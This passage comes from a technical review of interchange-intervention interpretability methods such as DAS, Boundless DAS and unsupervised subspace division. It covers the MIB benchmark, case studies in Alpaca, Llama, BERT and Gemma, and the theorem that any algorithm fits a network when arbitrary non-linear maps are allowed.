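where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the cell runs from 0 to 400. When β is 50, coordinate 390 has a weight of about 0.55 and coordinate 410 a weight of about 0.45, so the swap blends the base and source values of both. Moving the boundary slightly changes the blend and therefore the loss, which lets gradient descent move the boundary. During training, β falls from 50 to 0.1, at which point the two weights are practically 1 and 0. For the final test, the researchers round every weight to 1 or 0, and the swap is an ordinary one.

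The loss is otherwise the same as in DAS. As printed in the paper, it has no term that rewards a small cell. A cell that is too large can still raise the loss by copying unrelated information from the source, but keeping coordinates that don't affect the answer doesn't raise it.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters that follows instructions. The task was to say whether a price lies between two bounds. One of their example pairs shows how an algorithm labels a swap:

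| | Bounds | Price | Above the lower bound? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.50 to 7.50 | 1.50 | No | No |
| Source | 3.50 to 8.50 | 9.50 | Yes | No |

If we give the base the source's value for "above the lower bound", the algorithm combines it with the fact that 1.50 is below 7.50 and answers Yes. As in the four-bit example, the predicted answer differs from both original answers.

Each layer of Alpaca has 4,096 coordinates per token, so R has 16.8 million entries. One search used 20,000 pairs and took about an hour and a half on a single graphics processor. In the successful runs, each variable took up 5 to 10 percent of the layer, roughly 200 to 400 coordinates, and IIA stayed stable while the cell shrank. In the runs that Wu and colleagues count as failures, the cell shrank to nothing.

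They also checked how much of the score came from the learned rotation. For an algorithm with one variable for each bound, replacing that rotation with a random one lowered IIA from 83 to 53 percent at one of the best locations. In a model with random weights, the search reached up to 69 percent, only three points above the score from always giving the most common answer. The random-weight model's score fell to zero when they changed the prompts.

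### Dividing a layer without an algorithm

DAS can find only variables that somebody has thought of. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide a layer into subspaces using only its activations. They observe that much of what a model represents comes in groups of mutually exclusive alternatives. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "under". They expect a network to represent the alternatives of one group in a shared subspace, and groups that vary independently in orthogonal subspaces.

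If so, the right division of the layer into subspaces should make activations cluster. In the subspace for the previous word, all inputs with the same previous word should lie close together, whatever else differs between them. A wrong division mixes several variables in one subspace, and the points spread out because there are many more combinations of values than values of a single variable.

We can see this in the AND network. Along h1, its four activations lie at 0, 0.34, 0.94 and 1.28, so each is 0.34 from its nearest neighbour. The same is true along h2. Along z1, the activations lie at 0, 1, 0 and 1, so each has a neighbour at distance 0, as it does along z2. Choosing the rotation with the smallest distances would recover z1 and z2 without using AND.

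Huang and Hahn's objective generalises this. They rotate N activations with R, cut the rotated coordinates into S blocks, and minimise

(1/N) · Σ over blocks s, Σ over activations n, of distance( ĥ_n in block s, its nearest neighbour in block s ),

where ĥ_n is the rotated activation. The search cannot cheat by shrinking everything, because a rotation preserves the lengths of activations.

Another justification for the objective doesn't depend on groups of alternatives. The distance to the nearest neighbour is a rough measure of entropy, the uncertainty about where a point lies. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole layer, so if the entropies of the blocks add up to less than before, the blocks must share less information. The objective therefore favours blocks that are as independent as possible. The link to entropy is loose because the standard estimate uses the logarithm of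 the distance, and Huang and Hahn left the logarithm out after finding that it didn't help.

A separate procedure sets the block sizes. It starts with many small blocks of equal size and trains R for a while. It then estimates the mutual information between every pair of blocks and divides it by the number of coordinates in the pair. It merges pairs for which this value is above a threshold, and continues training until no pair is above it.

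In artificial data with two groups of twenty alternatives packed into twelve dimensions, this method recovered two six-dimensional subspaces, one for each group. With more features and groups, the result was close but imperfect, because the rotation sometimes got stuck.

For a real model, Huang and Hahn used GPT-2 Small. Earlier studies had worked out how it handles certain sentences and where it keeps particular pieces of information. Huang and Hahn changed one such piece in the input, copied one block at a time from the changed run into the original run, and measured how much each block affected the output. If the division into blocks is right, nearly all of the effect should come from one block. They summarised the results with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks have equal effects and near 1 if a single block has all of the effect.

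The method's average coefficient over five such tests was 0.71. The best alternative, which clusters the features of a sparse autoencoder, scored 0.56. Principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) scored 0.38 or 0.32, depending on their order, and blocks of plain neurons scored 0.21, the same as a random rotation. The method's lead is less clear than these averages suggest, because they combine raw effects with effects adjusted for the size and variance of the blocks. On raw effects alone, the clusters did better in two of the five tests. Huang and Hahn also used these tests to choose their method's settings.

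To interpret a block, they looked for inputs with similar activations in it. For the word "a" in one sentence, these were other occurrences of "a" in one block. In another block they were words that also followed "under", in a third, words at about the same position, and in a fourth, texts about licences and permissions. Each block seemed to keep its role across inputs. This input-side reading describes a whole variable, whereas a label for a neuron or feature usually describes one value.

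The method also worked on models with up to two billion parameters. After reading that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, a model can complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in" with "Literature", from the text, or "Physics", from memory. If both mentions of his name are replaced with an invented one, the model has no remembered answer to give, and if only the first is replaced, the text is about someone else. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, copying one block of 256 coordinates from a run with both names replaced made the model always follow the text, but copying it from a run with only the first replaced did not. A block of 64 coordinates affected only the use of the text.

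These experiments test whether an effect is concentrated in one place, not whether every value of a variable has the effect that an algorithm predicts, which IIA measures. The blocks also begin with at least 32 coordinates, so a variable with only a few values may share its block with other variables. Some of the small blocks had no clear meaning.

### What each method needs

A simpler way to use an algorithm is to keep the coordinates fixed and learn only which ones to copy. Each coordinate has a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to use. Training adjusts these numbers on sample swaps, and the final mask either keeps or drops each coordinate. The coordinates can be neurons, principal components or sparse autoencoder features. Principal components and autoencoder features come from activations alone, but choosing which of them to copy still requires an algorithm.

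| Method | Hypothesised algorithm | Size of the cell | Base and source pairs with predicted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Needed | Chosen in advance | Needed |
| Boundless DAS | Needed | Learned | Needed |
| Mask over neurons, principal components or autoencoder features | Needed to choose coordinates | Learned | Needed |
| Huang and Hahn's division | Not needed | Learned, given a starting size and a merging threshold | Needed only for testing |

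Muratore and Mathis's method falls between these because it needs a rule for how a swap should change the answer but not a full algorithm.

### The MIB benchmark

Researchers long tested such methods on different tasks, which made it hard to tell whether a new one was better. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, proposed a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two tracks asks methods to locate a given variable, and scores them by swaps on new inputs. It has five tasks:

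- In multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, the variables are the position of the correct option and its letter.
- School science questions from a collection called ARC have the same two variables.
- In two-digit addition, the variable is whether the units carry a one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, the swap should change the answer from 42 to 32.
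- In questions about cities, from a collection called RAVEL, the variables are the city's country, continent and language.
- In sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the variables are the identity and position of the repeated name.

The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, and GPT-2 Small, though not every model is tested on every task. Swaps count only if the model answers the original inputs correctly. The table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1 in percent, averaged over layers, with the figure for the best layer in brackets.

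| Variable | DAS | Plain neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the option (colours) | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Position of the option (colours) | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the option (science) | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Carried one | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
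| Continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

DAS has the highest average in every row and for the other models too, except that plain neurons are slightly ahead for the carried one in Gemma-2 (33 against 31). It also came first on the sentences about Mary and John, where the score is an error in the model's preference between the two names. Mueller and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because DAS is the only method here that uses the algorithm to construct its coordinates as well as to choose among them. They treat its scores as a target for methods that don't.

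Comparing plain neurons with sparse autoencoders is more informative, because both use the same kind of mask. Neurons had the higher average in all sixteen cases where the two can be compared. For these variables, autoencoder features were no better than neurons for building a cell, though they may be easier to label. Mueller and colleagues also write that autoencoder features generally did worse than principal components, except on the colour questions, but their averages support this only for the science questions.

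In the best layer, copying the whole activation works perfectly for the option's letter, presumably because a late activation contains little besides the answer. It does badly on cities, where half the swaps should leave the answer unchanged.

No method found convincing evidence that the models represent the carried 1 in addition. Gemma-2's scores are at chance, and Llama-3.1's are not much better. The models either add without this variable or encode it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

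The benchmark is still open to new entries, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used it. One team entered this track, with two extensions of DAS. The first passes the rotated coordinates through tanh, a function that flattens large values, and the second adds a small neural network during training. On Llama-3.1, the tanh version raised the average for continents from 75 to 84, for countries from 58 to 70 and for languages from 63 to 72. The version with the added network did about as well. On the colour questions, the gains were at most four points. For the carried variable, the tanh version scored 53 and DAS scored 54, so this variable has still not been found.

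Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough search can learn to compute a variable that the model doesn't contain, and they ask for further controls before anyone treats such gains as discoveries about the model. It is unclear how far the warning applies to these scores, because the added network is used only during training.

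## What the method has found in language models

### How BERT compares two sentences

Geiger and colleagues, who introduced the digit-adding example in a 2021 paper, also tried swaps on a trained language model in that paper. They trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from a template with words such as "every", "some" and "no" before the nouns, so "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT classified 88.5 percent of new examples correctly, compared with 46 percent for an LSTM, a simpler network that reads the words one at a time.

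The hypothesised algorithm follows a tree from the bottom up. It compares matching words in the two sentences, combines the results into relations between phrases, and ends with the relation between the whole sentences. The algorithm has 14 intermediate variables. Geiger and colleagues looked for each one separately in 11 of BERT's 12 layers, mostly at the tokens of the words involved.

In a shortened example, "some happy baker" contradicts "no baker", because every happy baker is a baker. If a swap brings in the relation from another example, in which the first phrase is broader than the second, the algorithm should answer "neither", as it would for "some person" and "no happy baker".

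Geiger and colleagues used a stricter score than IIA. They took 1,000 examples that the network had classified correctly, used each as a base with every other as a source, and looked for the largest group in which every swap between members gave the predicted answer and at least one swap changed the answer. The largest group, with 383 examples, was for the relation between the two object phrases (such as "bread" and "stale bread") in BERT's fourth layer. Negation came next with 214, and the groups for eleven other variables had between 55 and 141. In the LSTM, no group had more than 25. The researchers could decode the object relation with probes from nearly every location they tried in BERT, although swaps worked at only a few.

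Even the best variable left more than 600 examples unexplained. The researchers also assembled each group after seeing which swaps worked, which gives no way to tell whether a new sentence belongs to it. BERT's training also included separate phrases labelled with the algorithm's own relations, and without those phrases its accuracy fell to 54.5 percent. Finding those relations inside the network is therefore less surprising than if they had been absent from training.

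### How Alpaca checks a price

Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS to compare four algorithms for deciding whether a price lies between two bounds. All four solve the task perfectly. Alpaca, which had not been trained for the task, was right 85 percent of the time.

| Intermediate variables | Highest IIA (%) | IIA with a random rotation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90 | about 50 |
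| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 86 | about 50 |
| The midpoint of the two bounds | 70 | about 60 |
| The two bounds together, as one variable | 72 | about 60 |

The search covered every fifth layer and all tokens from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. The two comparisons appeared most clearly around layer 10, shortly after the price, and again at the final token in later layers. They were much weaker at the tokens in between, so the model seems to compute them near the price and then copy them to the final token, where it produces the answer.

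The first two algorithms are compatible, since a model that makes both comparisons also makes the first. The useful contrast is with the other two, in which the model would store information about the bounds and compare the price with it later.

The learned cells also worked on prompts not used in the search. A cell found with the bounds 5.49 and 8.49 had an IIA of 95 percent with the bounds 2.51 and 5.51. Cells for both comparisons still reached 83 percent when Wu and colleagues put unrelated text before the question, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the highest IIA was 71 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model makes the same comparisons on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer.

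But each variable is the result of a comparison, so the study does not explain how the model computes that 1.50 is less than 2.50. The researchers also kept the bounds 2.50 to 7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many errors when the gap was smaller or larger.

### How Llama counts months

Language models represent the months as a circle, with the twelve names in calendar order on a suitable plane through the activations. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, published in May 2026, found that Llama-3.1 8B, when asked for the month six months after August, adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. The paper had tested whether the model instead moves six places around the circle. This was a natural guess because small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again after reaching a limit as the hours on a clock do, also use circles.

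The two hypotheses, for an offset n and a month with the number k, are:

- addition first: S = n + k, and the answer is the month with the number S mod 12
- modular addition: R = (n + k) mod 12, and the answer is the month with the number R.

In both, a remainder of 0 stands for December. For six months after August, S is 14 and R is 2. Like the two algorithms for the four-bit task, these give the same answer to every question, so we can't tell them apart from the model's correct answers.

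Llama answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55 percent when the count ran past December. If Llama were counting around a ring, crossing from December to January should be no harder than any other step, so these mistakes hint that it may be using another method.

The researchers then used DAS at the last token of the prompt to look for the starting month, the offset and the resulting month. They did the same for weekdays, for hours on a 24-hour clock and for plain sums such as "6+8=". The table gives the IIA in percent at layer 18 of the model's 32. The first two columns were measured just before the layer's MLP, which processes each token separately, and the last column just after it.

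| Task | Starting point | Offset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Plain sums | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

In questions about months, a swap with no effect would match the prediction for only about one pair in twelve. The IIA for the starting month falls by about 80 points after the MLP, so the model combines its two inputs in the MLP. However, these scores don't show which algorithm the model uses, because copying the result of "six months after August" into another question about months should give February whether the cell holds 14 or 2.

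To separate the hypotheses, the researchers needed a prompt in which 14 and 2 lead to different answers, such as a plain sum. They copied the result from a question about months into an unrelated sum, using the cells DAS had found for the two tasks.

| Source question | Answer to the sum if the cell holds S | Answer to the sum if the cell holds R |
|---|---|---|
| Two months after January | 3 | 3 |
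| Three months after December | 15 | 3 |
| Six months after August | 14 | 2 |

The model answered with S, or sometimes S plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and never with a month. Questions with the same month as the answer but different sums, such as 9 and 21 for September, led to different numbers. This is hard to reconcile with modular addition, because a cell that held only R would be the same for both. The researchers suggest that the extra 100 appears because questions about months never involve hundreds, which leaves that digit unset.

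The same swap helps explain the model's mistakes. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying its result into a sum can produce the correct total, 30. On questions like this one, the swap produced the right total 63 percent of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

Swaps in the other direction tested whether the later layers use the total. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer February. These swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks, and for months their success rate was about the same as the model's accuracy on ordinary questions. DAS had learned each cell from a single task, so it could not have fitted the cells to swaps between tasks.

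Probes found the ring at the month's own token throughout the model, but this step doesn't seem to use it. At the last token, the probes could not find the ring reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

The model stores the total on several circles of a different kind. For a period T, a pair of probes reads off

sin(2πS / T) and cos(2πS / T),

which together give a position on a dial with T steps. The dial with ten steps shows the last digit of S, and the dial with two steps shows whether S is odd or even. Probes trained on plain sums found dials with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the same probes found base-10 dials in the questions about months, weekdays and hours. This may be why the MIB benchmark found no convincing sign of a carried 1 in the same model. A dial with ten steps gives the last digit of a sum without any carrying.

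About 0.2 percent of the neurons in the layer's MLP, 28 in all, perform most of this computation. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the others in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86 percent. The researchers also turned the dials by hand, for example from 7 to 6 on "four months after March" so that the model would answer June. This is weaker evidence than the swaps, because it worked on average but failed on many individual prompts, and it required ten times the normal signal strength.

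The paper offers no good explanation for its weekday results. When the researchers copied weekday results into sums, the answers came out as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. Turning the dials worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The paper also leaves open how the model turns 14 into February, whether the model counts backwards in a similar way, and whether other models do the same.

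### How models keep track of beliefs

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied stories in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in the cup. If the question is about Bob's belief instead, it should answer "unknown" unless the story says he could see Carla. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered more than 90 percent of such questions correctly.

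The hypothesised algorithm has four steps:

1. Number the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance.
2. Store the numbers of the character and the container alongside each drink.
3. Find the drink whose stored numbers match the character and container in the question, and retrieve its number.
4. Use that number to retrieve the word for the drink.

A swap at the last token of the prompt can show whether the activation there holds the number or the word. The base prompt is the story above with the question about Carla's cup. In the source story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea". If the copied activation holds the word, the model should answer "tea". If it holds only "the first drink", the model should answer "beer", the first drink in the base story, which is wrong for both stories.

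Copying any layer from 34 to 52 consistently gave "beer", and copying the layers after 56 gave "tea" in all 80 pairs. If the swap had no effect, the answer would stay "coffee" and the IIA would be zero. Further swaps showed that the numbers of the characters and containers were stored at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34 and with the drinks in layers 33 to 38.

When the story says one character can see the other, the model retrieves extra information about the character being watched. Prakash and colleagues think this information is the character's number, but they could not be sure because there were only two characters.

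Prakash and colleagues had to write their own stories because most existing tests of this kind are too hard for the models or can't be changed one detail at a time. In one story from BigToM, an existing collection, someone opens a gate and causes a flood. If the gate stays shut in the altered version, the flood in the rest of the story makes no sense. The swaps they could repeat on BigToM gave similar results, with the number of the answer at the last token in layers 33 to 51. Their own prompts also spelled out when a character forms a belief, so the experiments show how the model applies a stated rule more than what it knows about people.

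### When a list gets longer

With two characters, everything is either first or last. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether order of appearance is still enough in longer lists. One of their base prompts states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They then copied the activation at the last token from the source to the base. Each hypothesis about its content predicts a different answer:

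| What the copied activation holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| A position (the second pair) | Jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the source's answer (pie) | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tea |

In Gemma-2 2B with lists of twenty groups, the answer depended almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20 percent of answers. Many other answers came from groups near the predicted position, which suggests that the model's position information was imprecise there. The name and the pointer then helped it select the right item.

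The model uses a pointer because a token in these models can receive information only from earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", nothing about tea can reach the token "Tim", so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name that has "tea" stored with it. To check that the usual layer held a pointer and not the answer word itself, the researchers used a source whose answer, such as "cod", never appears in the base. Copying the usual layer did not make the model say "cod", but copying the next layer did.

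They combined the three mechanisms in one algorithm, which gives the item in group i the score

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_name · [i = i_L] + w_pointer · [i = i_R].

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups picked out by position, name and pointer. N is a bell curve centred on i_P with a width σ that depends on the position. Each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to the results of swaps.

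The match between the algorithm's predicted probabilities and the model's was scored from 0, for distributions with no overlap, to 1, for identical distributions. The combined algorithm averaged 0.95 on held-out combinations of the three groups. Position alone averaged 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all items as equally likely. Each comparison used probabilities averaged over 150 swaps, so the 0.95 does not mean that the algorithm predicts 95 percent of answers.

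The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but it changed when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups. With about 10,000 extra tokens, the name had less influence, and position carried almost no information in the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The algorithm for beliefs might need similar additions in a story with twenty characters, since the evidence for it comes from the two positions where order works best.

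### From short questions to open-ended text

All of these tasks use short prompts built from templates, and nearly all have answers of a word or two. Researchers also knew at least one way to solve each task before they looked inside the model. The method depends on these features. Templates make it easy to write a source that differs from the base in a chosen way, and short answers make predictions easy to check. In most experiments, the researchers also kept only questions that the model answered correctly.

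Open-ended requests rarely meet any of these conditions. There is no agreed algorithm for writing a persuasive letter, and a swap could change the letter in many acceptable ways. Changing one detail of a long document can also make the rest incoherent, as in the flood example. A researcher could still test one variable inside a longer task, such as the total Llama computes when working out a date, but would have to find the token at which the model uses it.

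Some findings carry over to new prompts. The comparisons found in Alpaca were still present with unrelated text added and with a different answer format, and the 28 neurons found in Llama also mattered for questions with new wording. But the accepted account of how models look up items in a list proved inadequate when the number of groups rose from a few to twenty, although the task was otherwise the same. An algorithm found in a two-sentence story may therefore not describe the model in a long conversation.

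The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The newest are from 2024, and the largest, Llama-3.1 405B, was used only in the study of beliefs. More recent models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so a total like 14 may appear in the text. A swap at one token might then have little effect, because the model can still get the number from the text it has already written.

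## Assumptions about encoding, and why many meanings can fit

Before looking for a variable in a layer, a researcher has to decide which changes of coordinates to allow. That decision rests on an assumption about how networks store information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* distinguishes three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Where a variable can be | Change of coordinates before a swap |
|---|---|---|
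| Privileged bases | In a set of neurons | None |
| Linear representation | In a linear subspace, such as a line or plane | A rotation or another invertible linear map |
| Non-linear representation | Anywhere, including along curves | Any invertible map |

An invertible map never sends two different activations to the same place, so we can undo it after a swap and run the rest of the network. Rotations are invertible, but other invertible linear maps can also stretch the layer or tilt its axes towards each other, and non-linear ones can bend it too.

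DAS searches often used a rotation to find variables that no tested set of neurons could isolate, which supports the linear hypothesis over the first one. The clearest evidence for non-linear encoding comes from small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence that they read one symbol at a time. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that these networks store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a length. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie on the same line, so the two positions have no separate subspaces. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map.

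Part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* counts this as non-linear encoding, whereas Geiger and colleagues call it a linear feature with more than one dimension. The second description is more useful for swaps, because a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate.

### Three algorithms for one network

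The choice of maps matters even for the network that computes AND, whose hidden layer rotates the two input bits by 20 degrees. Its output is 1 if a total, equal to a + b, is exactly 2. Here are three algorithms that all compute AND correctly:

- V1 = a and V2 = b. The answer is 1 if both are 1.
- E = (a equals b). The answer is 1 if E is True and a is 1.
- O = (at least one bit is 1). The answer is 1 if O is True and a equals b.

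| Algorithm | Neurons as they are | Rotation | Invertible linear map | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | Fails | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| E | Fails | Fails | Fits | Fits |
| O | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fits |

We have already seen that undoing the rotation makes every swap work for V1 and V2. It doesn't help with E. With 1, 0 as the base and 0, 0 as the source, the algorithm takes E = True from the source, keeps a = 1 and answers 1. The network needs a total of 2 for that, but copying one rotated coordinate raises the total to 1.21 at most, whichever rotation we use. (Copying both coordinates makes it 0.)

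Tilting the axes solves the problem. We describe the layer by a and b − a, and let b − a be the cell for E, with 0 meaning True. In the same swap, a stays at 1 and b − a changes from −1 to 0, so b becomes 1, the total is 2 and the output is 1. The other fifteen swaps also match the algorithm.

No linear map works for O. Copying O from 1, 0 into 0, 0 should change the answer to 1, which means raising the total from 0 to 2. Copying it from 0, 1 should do the same. Under a linear map these effects add up, so copying from 1, 1 raises the total to 4. The network then outputs 0, but the algorithm's answer is 1.

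### Any algorithm fits if any map is allowed

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, without a limit on the map, the same thing happens in general. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions, if we consider only interventions that come from swaps:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
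2. No two inputs give a layer the same activation.
3. From every layer, the network can still produce every answer, given a suitable activation.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The AND network meets all five, so we can use it to follow the proof for O:

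1. Number the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 0 and 0, 1 and 1, 1 from 1 to 4. Let the map send the activation for input number k to the pair (k, k).
2. Use the first coordinate as the cell for O. Its value map sends 1 to False and 2, 3 and 4 to True.
3. Swap the cell. With input 1 as the base and input 2 as the source, this gives (2, 1). No ordinary input produces this pair, so we can still choose which activation it stands for.
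4. Work out the algorithm's answer. The pair identifies both inputs. O is True on the source and the bits are equal on the base, so the answer should be 1.
5. Let the map translate (2, 1) back into an unused activation for which the network outputs 1. There are infinitely many, because any activation with a total of 2 will do.
6. Do the same for the other eleven mixed pairs. In all, five of the twelve need the answer 1 and seven need 0. Then pair off all remaining activations so that the map is invertible.

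The general proof uses the same idea. There are more real numbers than inputs, so every coordinate can hold a number that identifies the input. In a deeper network, the proof builds the map one layer at a time, and the spare coordinate carries earlier values forward.

In this construction, the map identifies both inputs, computes O, combines it with the rest and looks up an activation that gives the right answer. The network's later layers only turn that activation into the answer. A perfect score is therefore very little evidence of how the network computes AND.

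The second condition is the most restrictive. Our network for the four-bit task violates it, because its sixteen inputs produce only nine hidden activations. No map can restore a distinction that the layer has discarded, so the earlier argument that this layer cannot represent W1 (whether a equals c) holds for every map, not just for rotations. But transformers seem to discard very little. The paper proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, if we ignore numerical rounding.

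### Can training find such maps?

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but a researcher would still have to find it. To test whether one can be found, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* repeats the DAS experiments on the hierarchical equality task with three kinds of map. The first leaves neurons as they are and adds the most helpful ones to a cell one at a time. The second is a rotation. The third is a reversible network, which is a small neural network in which every layer can be run backwards. The network being studied answered more than 99 percent of questions correctly.

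Neurons generally scored worst. With rotations, the two equalities became much harder to find in the third layer, as in the original experiments, but with the reversible network, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The original result therefore seems to show only where a rotation can still separate the two equalities, rather than where the network combines them.

A third algorithm, which stores the first object and does everything else in one step, scored about 50 percent with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist if its conditions hold. Further tests suggested that the hidden layers contained the first object's identity, and the researchers concluded that their reversible network was too small to use it. So training can find a map that is much less accurate than the best one that exists.

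The most flexible maps also reached over 80 percent accuracy on untrained networks, where chance is 50 percent. The result was even more striking in Pythia, a family of open language models, tested in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was like the earlier one about Mary and John. After a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, recording whether the two names appear in the same order the second time.

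Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task, but before training, models of every size could be matched to the algorithm with an IIA of 100 percent. The two smallest models matched the algorithm somewhat less well after training than before it, possibly because their activations had become too similar for the map to separate.

The match can be perfect even for an untrained model, which breaks the theorem's fifth condition. The proof suggests an explanation. The model's own ability matters only when nothing is swapped, because the map and its inverse then cancel out. A swap between two different inputs, which is almost all that IIA tests, creates a mixed activation that the map can send wherever a match requires.

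### The reply from generalisation

A map that has memorised its training inputs should fail on new ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tested this by training the map on one set of names and evaluating it on another, and IIA on the new names was low. The researchers describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because it requires perfect information about every hidden state.

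Ordinary held-out examples are not enough to catch the problem. The near-perfect scores above came from test pairs that the map had not seen but that resembled the training pairs too closely. A useful test has to change something the map could have memorised. The cells that Boundless DAS found in Alpaca passed such a test, since they still worked with new price bounds.

Geiger and colleagues centre their reply on generalisation, and connect the theorem to an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program, because we can always pair the object's states with the program's. The usual answer, which David Chalmers developed in the 1990s, is to require separate parts of the object to match separate parts of the program, and to influence each other as the program's parts do. The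 new theorem shows that even this requirement excludes almost nothing if the parts can be any function of the object's state.

They accept the result. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and they count a network as implementing an algorithm even when the map is very complicated, because the map still lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. We usually want an explanation to tell us what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, as well as to account for the behaviour we have already recorded.

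They illustrate this with a child who can say whether two pairs of face pictures show the same relation. If the child compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the two results, the same procedure should work with arrows. If the child fails with arrows, the state we had labelled "same" represented at most sameness of faces. Likewise, a model that compares a price with two bounds should work whether the price is in dollars or lira. We can predict these successes from an algorithm only if new inputs reach the same cell and give it the right value, which is unlikely when the cell exists only under a contrived map.

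This reply is convincing for tasks with an open-ended range of inputs. It helps less with the four-bit task, where we can test all sixteen inputs and there is nothing left to predict. It also changes the question from which algorithm a network uses to which algorithms are more useful to know about, given that the network implements all of them.

### Limiting or reporting the complexity of the map

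Another response is to prefer simple maps, or at least to report how complex a map had to be. The complexity required can be informative even when the final score is not. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a reversible network with eight layers gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. Networks with one or two layers did so only later in training. Rotations came close only towards the end, and their scores rose roughly along with the model's ability to do the task. The model began to acquire that ability around training step 3,000.

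The researchers suspect that the rotations were tracking the real mechanism, but say they cannot justify this formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have supplied part of the solution.

Researchers had the same argument about probes. A complex probe can recover more information from a layer than a simple one, but it may do so by memorising examples. Some researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise. Others reported a probe's accuracy alongside its complexity, or measured how many bits it takes to describe the probe and its errors. None of these proposals settled the argument, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* advises choosing the class of maps case by case.

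If there were independent grounds for expecting linear encoding, the choice would be easier. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, look for them in the design of transformers. Attention moves information between tokens by multiplying it by a matrix, and the model's final scores for the next token come from another matrix. A step like this reads a property of the activation h as

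w · h,

where the weights w are the same in every context. Changes to h at right angles to w have no effect on the result, so whatever the step reads must lie along w.

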